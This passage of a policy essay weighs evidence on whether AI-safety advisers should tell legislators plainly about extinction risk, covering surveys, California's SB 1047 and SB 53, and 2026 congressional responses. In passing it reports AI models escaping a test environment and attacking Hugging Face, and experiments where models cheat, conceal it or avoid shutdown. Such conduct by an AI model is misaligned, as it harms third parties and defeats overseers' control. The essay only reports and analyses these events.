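Most lawmakers would belong in the top one or two rows. The newcomers' reaction fits Alfour's view that people mainly need to hear about the danger, and is some evidence that a blunt speaker needn't put them off. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the audience's median answer was already around 50% before the talk. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results. There was no control group, one of the two authors was the speaker, and people who have just heard a warning may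 feel some pressure to agree with it, even anonymously.

The experts' row deserves some attention, although only two people in it changed their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to use the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing. If so, a newcomer's alarm might shrink after she talks to a knowledgeable sceptic, and legislators meet many of them. A second survey a month later would have shown how much of the change lasted.

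Shorter warnings also appear to work, though the evidence is weaker. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. However, participants judged for themselves how much their views had changed, and they could guess the desired answer from the material.

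### Agreeing is easier than ranking

The public has broadly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement since it appeared. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports 59% agreement and 26% disagreement. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, and many named climate change. A YouGov poll in July 2023 found 70% agreement among American voters, but a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates found only about 40% agreement.

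Survey respondents can agree that something should be a priority without ranking it above other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

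About 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 of 27 percentage points) put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 of 73). Both figures are rough because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on how voters ranked it. In a discussion of the poll, which came a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change this.

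A legislator who reads these figures will see few votes to gain by acting on extinction risk and little punishment for ignoring it, which is discouraging for campaigners. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens on issues the public doesn't rank highly. What an expert says in a private meeting could therefore matter more on extinction risk than on inflation or immigration.

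### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Some people who study AI's present harms want advisers to say less about extinction because they fear the subject takes attention from problems such as biased algorithms and surveillance. *Big bang, low bar*, which discusses public debate about such risks, quotes a call in a *Nature* editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

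Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. They read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a favourable result afterwards.

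In the largest experiment on any of these questions, people worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whatever they had read. Headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich news release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a warning about extinction makes ordinary readers forget about bias or surveillance.

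AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, argues instead that extinction narratives misdirect money and political attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also cite a fellow whom the funder's programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

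The experiments can't refute Müller and Spielkamp's claim. A reader can worry about extinction and biased algorithms at the same time, but committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. A test of the claim would have to trace whether money or hearings moved away from present harms, or whether concern about extinction brought in funds and time that AI would not otherwise have had. Their figures show that safety research received a great deal of money, but not who would have received it instead.

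They also object that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs every present concern, including human rights. They add that a survey of experts collects personal judgements about something unprecedented, and that expressing these as percentages makes them look like measurements. An adviser who puts the risk at 25% doesn't need to count future people to argue that it matters, but the point about surveys is a good reason for her to call the figure a judgement.

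Müller and Spielkamp also complain that people who talk about superintelligence treat it as inevitable, and that governments therefore stop asking whether anyone should build it. This complaint fits some company executives better than it fits people who criticize silence about extinction risk. Müller and Spielkamp list Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a shutdown as a pessimistic example, but someone who demands a worldwide halt presumably thinks one is possible. ControlAI asks legislators whether anyone should build superintelligence, which is the question AlgorithmWatch wants them to ask.

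### Whether advocacy costs experts their credibility

Insiders who treat credibility as something they can use up are predicting how listeners will react. John Kotcher and colleagues tested a similar prediction about climate scientists in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of information to a call for a particular policy.

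People found the scientist highly credible in five of the six versions, including the one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between versions, so in this experiment his loss of credibility did not spread to his colleagues in the way tlevin fears it does in AI policy.

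If AI policy works the same way, an adviser would risk more by recommending an unpopular remedy than by describing the danger. She could give the legislator her estimate of extinction risk fairly freely, and take more care when discussing a halt. But most climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, while many AI researchers reject a 25% estimate of extinction risk. The participants also judged a stranger from a single statement, whereas a legislator who has known an adviser for years may be more forgiving or feel more let down.

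### Blunt groups and moderate groups

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. It can help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. Researchers call these positive and negative radical flank effects.

The effect of blunt speakers on moderate ones matters here because Soares and the insiders both tend to argue as if one rule should apply to everybody. A division of labour between MIRI and more pragmatic groups may be best if blunt speakers help the moderates, but if they hurt them, Leicht is right to want distance between the two.

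*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate. People who learned of a radical faction supported the moderate faction more than people who did not. Both groups read the same description of the moderates, who seemed less radical only by contrast. This is good evidence that radicals do not always reduce support for moderates in the same movement.

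The experiments are much better evidence that radical tactics can help moderate groups than that talk of extinction helps anybody. Radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, produced the effect, and a radical agenda alone did not. An adviser who politely tells a senator that she puts the risk of extinction at one in four is stating an alarming belief, but her tactics are conventional. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect that she will make her colleagues look better or worse by comparison. They also measured support for a group, and a senator can like a think tank without voting for the bill it supports.

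Even a positive effect would not excuse moderates who hide their beliefs. A think tank that expects no catastrophe can benefit from MIRI's reputation without misleading anyone. But if its staff privately share MIRI's fears, they benefit because a senator wrongly believes that they don't. The division of labour is then a more organised form of the silence that Leahy and Alfour complain about.

### From survey panels to a legislator's office

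Researchers have surveyed the public and AI experts far more often than politicians. One exception is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports survey waves from 2022 and 2023 and notes that few studies cover political elites. Such a survey can record what officials think about AI's risks and regulation, but it can't show how they would react if an adviser told them she feared extinction. Local officials also don't write national AI laws.

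Some of the findings about the public probably also apply to private meetings with lawmakers. Most lawmakers are new to the subject, so they may respond to a clear explanation as the Harvard newcomers did, though less strongly. A real incident should make the danger more believable to them, as it did for the focus groups. They can presumably also worry about two things at once, so mentioning extinction shouldn't make them stop caring about bioweapons, though it does use up some of the adviser's half-hour.

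The ranking of themes is much less likely to carry over. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to choose between single sentences, while a legislator can ask the adviser what she means, object to her answer and invite her back. He also has to think about donors, party leaders and the next election. Most important, a survey respondent has no continuing relationship with the person who wrote the message. The insiders worry most about losing such a relationship, and none of these studies measured that loss.

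An experiment could. Advisers would offer half-hour briefings on AI to legislators' offices and assign the offices that accept at random to one of three versions:

- The adviser talks only about bioweapons.
- She gives the same talk, shortened, and adds plainly that she puts the chance of extinction at 25% and that many experts disagree.
- She adds the same estimate but apologises for how strange it sounds.

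All three versions would end with a request for the same testing rule. Over the following year, the researchers would record whether each office agreed to a second meeting, introduced the adviser to a colleague, supported the rule in public and voted for it. They would also have someone from another safety group ask each office for a meeting, to find out whether one person's bluntness makes offices less willing to meet others. The advisers would write down beforehand the reactions they expected, to test Soares's explanation of why insiders stay silent.

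The main practical problem is getting a large enough sample. If half the offices supported the rule after one version and 45% after another, the researchers would need about 1,600 offices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The US Congress is far too small for that, so a study that precise would have to use state legislatures, which together have more than 7,000 members. Detecting a 20-point gap would take far fewer offices, and insiders who expect to lose access to policymakers are predicting a gap at least that large.

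The bioweapons briefings would mislead legislators by the critics' standard, though the researchers could tell every office at the end of the year what the briefings had left out. Alternatively, they could have all the advisers mention extinction and vary only whether it comes at the beginning or the end of the half-hour. Every office would then hear about extinction during the meeting, but the experiment would no longer test whether advisers keep their access by leaving it out.

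## Whether plain warnings or AI progress moved the political debate

Nobody has run such an experiment on legislators, so both sides argue from what politicians have done. Both cite as evidence the defeat of California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

Soares has described the bill as more or less a demand for annual safety reports, but it went further. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers of advanced models would have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general and have a way to turn off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act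 (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists annual audits, a regulatory board and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Under SB 1047, companies would still have decided much of what their safety plans contained. thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. When Emmett Shear, a technology executive, asked how the bill would make the world safer, another supporter replied in *What is SB 1047 for?* that it wasn't sufficient and mostly gave legal force to promises companies had already made, but was one piece of the regulatory system the supporter ultimately wanted. This supporter was openly backing a weaker measure than their goal, though on a forum that few legislators read.

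The bill called the danger "critical harm". Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, gives cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a harm generally had to involve mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage to qualify. The definition also covered such harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, which was the closest the text came to describing loss of control. Soares saw at most a very faint allusion to extinction in the bill.

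Legislators who read their briefing papers did encounter warnings about extinction. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They warned of several risks, from entrenched inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The Assembly later passed the bill by 48 votes to 16. The warning evidently didn't stop a majority from supporting the bill, although nobody asked the members to endorse the warning itself.

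### Three explanations of the veto

Soares wanted the bill to name extinction. A friend of his who helped draft it thought it was already too controversial, and Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares explains that he wanted rules designed for the extinction threat and a statement that they addressed "a looming danger described by a variety of scientists and industry leaders", not the same bill with a few frightening words added. ControlAI later took a similar approach with its British statement.

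Newsom's own reasons don't fit any of these explanations neatly. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill chose which models to cover by the cost and amount of computing used to develop them, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

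Soares and Newsom both worried that the bill would falsely reassure people, Soares because he thought it made a deadly problem look manageable with paperwork, and Newsom because he thought it covered the wrong models. Newsom's objection would also have applied to a bill that named extinction but still covered only the largest models. His published reasons may not be his real ones, however. Gluck reports strong resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, and Shlegeris suspects that the companies and investors who lobbied against the bill eventually persuaded Newsom.

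Many opponents did treat the bill as red tape, as Soares complains. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* includes comments from a venture capitalist who called the bill "an attack on AI innovation" and another critic who said it would hurt start-ups. But it also includes one from a critic who traced the debate back to the 2023 statement on extinction and accused that statement of stoking fears of AI taking over. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical "existential" risks and neglected demonstrable harms.

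Leaving the word "extinction" out of the bill did not keep it out of the debate, because opponents knew who had sponsored the bill and could bring up extinction themselves. Supporters were hurt by their association with the warning, while the bill made no case for it. This is a reason to doubt that mild wording will hide the fears of a bill's sponsors. It doesn't show that naming extinction would have won votes, because Lofgren presumably would have objected even more.

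The vote counts weaken the friend's explanation. By June 2024 the Senate had passed the bill by 32 to 1. Soares says the legislature then quickly removed what little force the early drafts had, and *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the Senate's final vote in August as 30 to 9. Opposition grew even though the bill had become weaker. The industry's campaign probably explains most of that growth, and without the amendments the vote might have been closer still. But the concessions didn't win over the bill's opponents, and a slightly weaker version might have faced the same campaign.

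Soares also argued that, since we now know the real bill failed, a bolder one might have had a better chance, even if it seemed less likely to pass beforehand. How much better depends on how undecided Newsom was. If he was wavering, he could have signed a different bill on a different day, but if he had firmly decided against regulating the largest developers, a bolder bill would have failed too. The same reasoning supports the friend's case at least as much, since a weaker bill would also have had another chance.

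A more boldly worded bill could also have lost supporters. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by one of the bill's backers, describes Economic Security Project Action as a general progressive non-profit that wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared. The group had proposed CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for academics and others, which became part of the same bill as the safety rules. The group might have kept supporting a bill about human extinction, or it might have chosen to pursue CalCompute separately.

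The two sides also disagree about how the failed bill affected public debate. Its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that it had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Newsom agreed that it had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Soares suspects that it hardened leading Democrats such as Newsom and Nancy Pelosi against doing much, and signaled to everyone listening that they couldn't mention extinction and be taken seriously. The bill may well have led people to talk more about AI safety, but about a smaller danger than the one Soares had in mind.

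### What California passed instead

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker law that Wiener had also written. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called an earlier draft narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch", because it relied on company disclosures. Large developers have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a standard they have to meet.

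| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | mass casualties or $500 million in damage | more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | submit to the attorney general and follow | publish and follow |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days |
| Annual outside audit | yes | no |
| Ability to shut models down | yes | no |

The same governor rejected the stronger bill and signed the weaker one a year later, which seems to support Shlegeris and the friend, who had guessed that a weaker bill might pass. Other things had changed in that year, including AI itself, but removing the audits and the shutdown duty must have made the law easier for companies to accept.

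Neither bill named extinction, so comparing them tests the effect of asking for less, not the effect of candour. SB 53 is, if anything, slightly plainer about the danger, since its catastrophic risks include a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Not every change in the legislature made the text milder. The earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, and by September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was describing one of more than 50. An adviser can therefore cite SB 53 as a reason to ask for modest rules, but not as a reason to keep quiet about why she wants them.

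California has since gone further. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which requires the state to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither includes the shutdown duty in SB 1047. Over two years the state has enacted a good part of that bill through separate laws, as tlevin's ratchet idea would predict. But the latest two came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so an alarmed legislature might have passed them even without SB 53.

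### Capabilities, warnings and the year 2023

The dispute in Washington is about what changed politicians' minds. Shlegeris thinks they have become more receptive to arguments about AI danger, and more willing to admit their sympathy, almost entirely because AI has become more capable. If so, an adviser who kept quiet in 2023 lost little, because legislators would become more receptive anyway once they saw what the systems could do.

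Soares accepts that AI progress had some effect but thinks Shlegeris exaggerates it. He began meeting congressional and other staff in the summer of 2023, and they received him so well that he told Yudkowsky the world was ready for a book. The dinner at which an elected official brought up superintelligence took place in late 2024, before OpenAI announced o3, a model with much stronger reasoning, and before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington with a cheap and capable rival. Soares agrees that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek, but officials had already been receptive enough to shock onlookers.

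In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky write that people they know in policy have spent years raising problems such as chatbot-assisted bioterrorism. As far as they can tell, this has produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. Blunt warnings haven't either, so far, and a defender of the milder approach would say that she was trying to get testing rules, some of which now exist.

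Soares dates the welcome he got to 2023, so the models of 2025 can't explain it, although models already available then might. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and most officials were encountering a fluent chatbot for the first time.

At a White House briefing that same month, a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, recalls that the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't suppress her laughter. GPT-4 was already out. A few months later, staff in Washington were listening seriously to Soares, although no clearly stronger model had been released. In between, Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and he and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction.

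This is probably the best evidence in the sequence that warnings can change what officials will listen to, because AI improved so little in those months, but it is still weak. A press secretary has reasons to laugh something off on camera that an aide doesn't have in a private meeting, and officials may have needed a few months to try GPT-4. The people who changed the mood that spring were also a Nobel-level scientist and several chief executives, so their success is weak evidence of what would have happened if a think-tank analyst had said the same thing.

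In reply to Shlegeris, Soares also says he thinks stories such as "the AI cheats and then hides it", and experiments in which a model sometimes avoids being shut down, have done at least as much to persuade officials as advances in capability. He suspects that the people who took such demonstrations and arguments to members of Congress caused much of the change, and that the blunt ones caused more of it than the others. He calls this a guess and gives no data on who told members what.

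The demonstrations make it hard to separate the effect of AI progress from the effect of warnings. A model has to be fairly capable before it can cheat and conceal it, so the experiments are a product of AI progress. But somebody also has to run the experiment, write it up and explain to a legislator why it matters. If both are necessary, it makes little sense to ask which of them moved Washington. An adviser can control only what she says about the capabilities.

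### Getting "extinction" into a government report

In the same discussion, Edouard Harris (2025), co-founder of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government, gave a very different account of 2023 from Soares's. He agreed that by 2025 people could be honest without being less effective, but he wrote that Soares's friend would have been right to be careful in 2023. Gladstone met a great deal of resistance behind the scenes when it tried to get words such as "extinction", and even "AGI", into a report. Harris wrote that people could push only so far before it became counterproductive.

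The report was almost certainly *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan that Gladstone prepared for the State Department, dated 26 February 2024. According to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the department paid $250,000 for it, and it drew on more than 200 interviews. It warned that unregulated AI could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". A notice at the front says its views are the authors' own, not the government's.

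Gladstone met resistance but published the phrase anyway. Harris doesn't say who objected, how the objections affected the final wording, or whether the company lost any influence. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet he saw "a lot of hype" in the report along with many real threats, but according to the article's headline, he still thought it was a good plan.

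Mark Beall, one of the three authors, also remained active in Washington. By July 2026 he was president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and was publicly backing a bipartisan bill on AI shutdowns. Putting his name to a warning about extinction didn't oblige him to repeat it in every statement, and he evidently still felt free to use lines with broader appeal. He told reporters, for example, that "brakes are the reason cars go fast".

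Harris and Soares may both be right about 2023. An aide can listen sympathetically to a visitor at no risk, but an official who allows the word "extinction" in a report her department paid for may have to defend it to her superiors. Harris recalls being lucky to find one sympathetic person among many sceptics in an office. Soares may have spent his time with the sympathetic ones. An adviser at the time could have spoken plainly in private meetings and still had trouble publishing.

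Harris himself gives most credit for the change to *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays from 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The mainstream press hardly covered it, but Harris says that everyone in the relevant government circles had read it by the end of the year. By mid-2025 whole offices were convinced that AGI was coming.

This supports neither side completely. The essays were an argument, so words did matter, and officials took AGI seriously before it existed. But Aschenbrenner's argument was largely about how quickly AI would advance and how the United States could stay ahead of China. An official persuaded that superintelligence was near could conclude that America should build it first. Vance took superintelligence seriously in this way when he worried that a pause would leave Americans under Chinese-controlled AI. Critics of silence want politicians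 to fear losing control of the technology, but a politician who believes only that it is powerful may do the opposite of what these critics want.

### What speaking out has cost and gained

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. The accusation followed an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his fear of the systems his company was building. Because Anthropic sells to the government, a public quarrel with the White House's main AI official was a more serious penalty than laughter at a press briefing. But Anthropic was also lobbying for rules that Sacks opposed, so he might have attacked it even if Clark had written nothing.

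Blunt warnings have also had some success, even with a reader who doubted their central claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, was the most sceptical of the national security professionals who commented on Soares and Yudkowsky's blunt book. He wrote that he doubted AI was on course to cause human extinction, but added that this might be a failure of imagination on his part and that the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

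Senator Bernie Sanders also heard blunt warnings. According to Transformer, he met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. By September he was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI more broadly. The order of events suggests that MIRI may have influenced him before any AI system had done anything as alarming as that attack. But Transformer points out that Sanders has built his career on opposing unaccountable billionaires, and a bill against AI companies would suit him even if he had never thought about extinction.

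His case raises a third explanation that neither Soares nor Shlegeris discusses. Voters may be angry about AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction or the latest models. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net favorability rating than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Alex McCoy of Humans First expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. A politician responding to that anger may start talking about extinction because it gives him one more argument.

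Openness to a subject can also fade. One reader of Soares's essay compared AI with climate change, writing that Greta Thunberg's "How dare you" speech was possible in 2019 and had some impact, but would no longer have been possible by 2025. If the same happens to AI, an adviser who waits for an even better moment could miss the current one.

### The summer of 2026

Congressman Ted Lieu signed the statement on extinction risk but still wanted a specific harm to legislate against. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face. Days later, on 23 July, Lieu's office announced that he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

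The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system threatened catastrophic harm, and a company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Like SB 1047, it selects models partly by cost, an approach Newsom had criticised. It also revives the shutdown requirement that California had twice left out of its laws.

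Lieu said that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" and may "even resist human intervention". This plainly describes loss of control, though the announcement doesn't mention extinction. The Hugging Face attack gave him the specific example of harm he had asked for. But the bill has several grades of intervention and two scales of penalty, and two congressmen and their staff are unlikely to have written it in a couple of days. They had probably been working on it already, and the attack made that week the right time to introduce it. ControlAI was among the groups that supported the bill.

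Seven weeks later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. On 10 September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Unnamed sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the effort. This is the most direct claim in the record that a plain warning about extinction prompted legislative work. Soares had earlier cited Cruz as an example of a politician who treated AI safety as an obstacle to American innovation.

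The claim needs some caution because it comes from people close to the talks, who may have wanted to connect their bill to that week's news. OpenAI had also emailed congressional offices on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, asking them to pass safety legislation. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote publicly that the company wanted mandatory national requirements. OpenAI had resisted SB 1047 in 2024, so its new position gave senators who had worried about the industry's opposition less to fear. Within three days they had an insider's warning, a leading company's request and reported negotiations, and nobody outside the talks can tell how much each contributed.

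LaCasse reports several other responses from those weeks. The reasons that politicians or their sources gave for them vary a good deal.

| Response in 2026 | Reason on record |
|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill, July | OpenAI's incident |
| Hawley's planned investigation of OpenAI, September | the Hugging Face attack |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's talks, September | mainly Coxon's resignation, say unnamed sources |
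| Lieu's renewed call for a "kill switch", September | Coxon's resignation |
| Sanders's briefing for fellow lawmakers, September | "extraordinary dangers" of AI |
| Proposed House select committee on AI | voters' concern, according to Bill Foster |

The incident's effect is clearest where politicians are responding to one company's actions. Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the attack and called the test that led to it "reckless". A politician can ask those questions without believing in superintelligence. A warning alone could hardly have prompted them, because without an attack Hawley would have had nothing to investigate.

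The effect of the warnings is much harder to isolate. Coxon spoke to people who had been reading about escaped AI systems for weeks, and the same resignation a year earlier might have earned him only a day of press coverage. The incident had also been public for seven weeks before the Senate talks came to light, so it may not have been enough to move Cruz and Thune by itself. But Congress spends most of August away from Washington, and they may just have been waiting to return.

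Sanders deliberately combined warnings about AI with evidence of what it had already done. He invited Hinton to address lawmakers in private, along with Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. A senator at such a meeting could hear from Hinton what AI might eventually do and from Cotra what it had already done. If he left alarmed, he probably couldn't say which speaker had alarmed him. The focus groups' strong response to the attack suggests that Cotra's part would matter a lot, especially to conservatives.

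Other insiders were speaking out by then too, including AI company employees in a letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and later that month he and Altman briefed the UN Security Council. These insiders were in a very different position from the adviser. When the head of an AI company says the technology may be advancing too fast, he is speaking against his apparent commercial interest, and he doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill for his next meeting. Coxon had given up a job. Their reception is good evidence that politicians will listen to people who build AI when they give warnings against their own interests, and weaker evidence that politicians will listen to an adviser who has always supported regulation.

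Disagreement continued despite better access. In September, President Trump rejected calls for guardrails, and his administration argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive. The White House had shared only the outlines of its own voluntary AI security framework with some companies. Congress sent the two bills to ban superintelligence to committee. Even LaCasse's account of the Senate talks describes the chance of passing any safety law before the November elections as possibly remote.

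Some American politicians have met people who talk about extinction, quoted them and, according to Semafor, started work on a bill because of one of them, so insiders can no longer say that politicians won't listen. Speaking candidly can also bring criticism, as Sacks's remarks about Anthropic show. But the order of events can't show how many politicians would have acted anyway, and politicians often give whatever happened most recently as their reason for acting.

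Comparing places would help, because new AI models reach most countries at about the same time but campaigners do not. If Shlegeris is right, legislators who have never met a campaigner should have changed their minds about as much as those who have. A reader of Soares's essay from Spain reported in 2025 that discussion of AI risk had reached European institutions but hardly any ordinary Spaniards. Spaniards could use the same chatbots as Americans, so AI progress alone had not started a public debate there. This is one person's impression, and it concerns citizens rather than politicians.

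Researchers could get better evidence from existing records. Before the Hugging Face attack, ControlAI had briefed staff at many congressional offices. Researchers could check whether members from those offices were quicker to support the shutdown bill than members whose offices had agreed to a briefing but not yet had one. Both groups would have been interested enough to accept a briefing, and would have seen the same AI progress and the same attack. If members from the briefed offices were no quicker to support the bill, that would be good evidence for Shlegeris's view.
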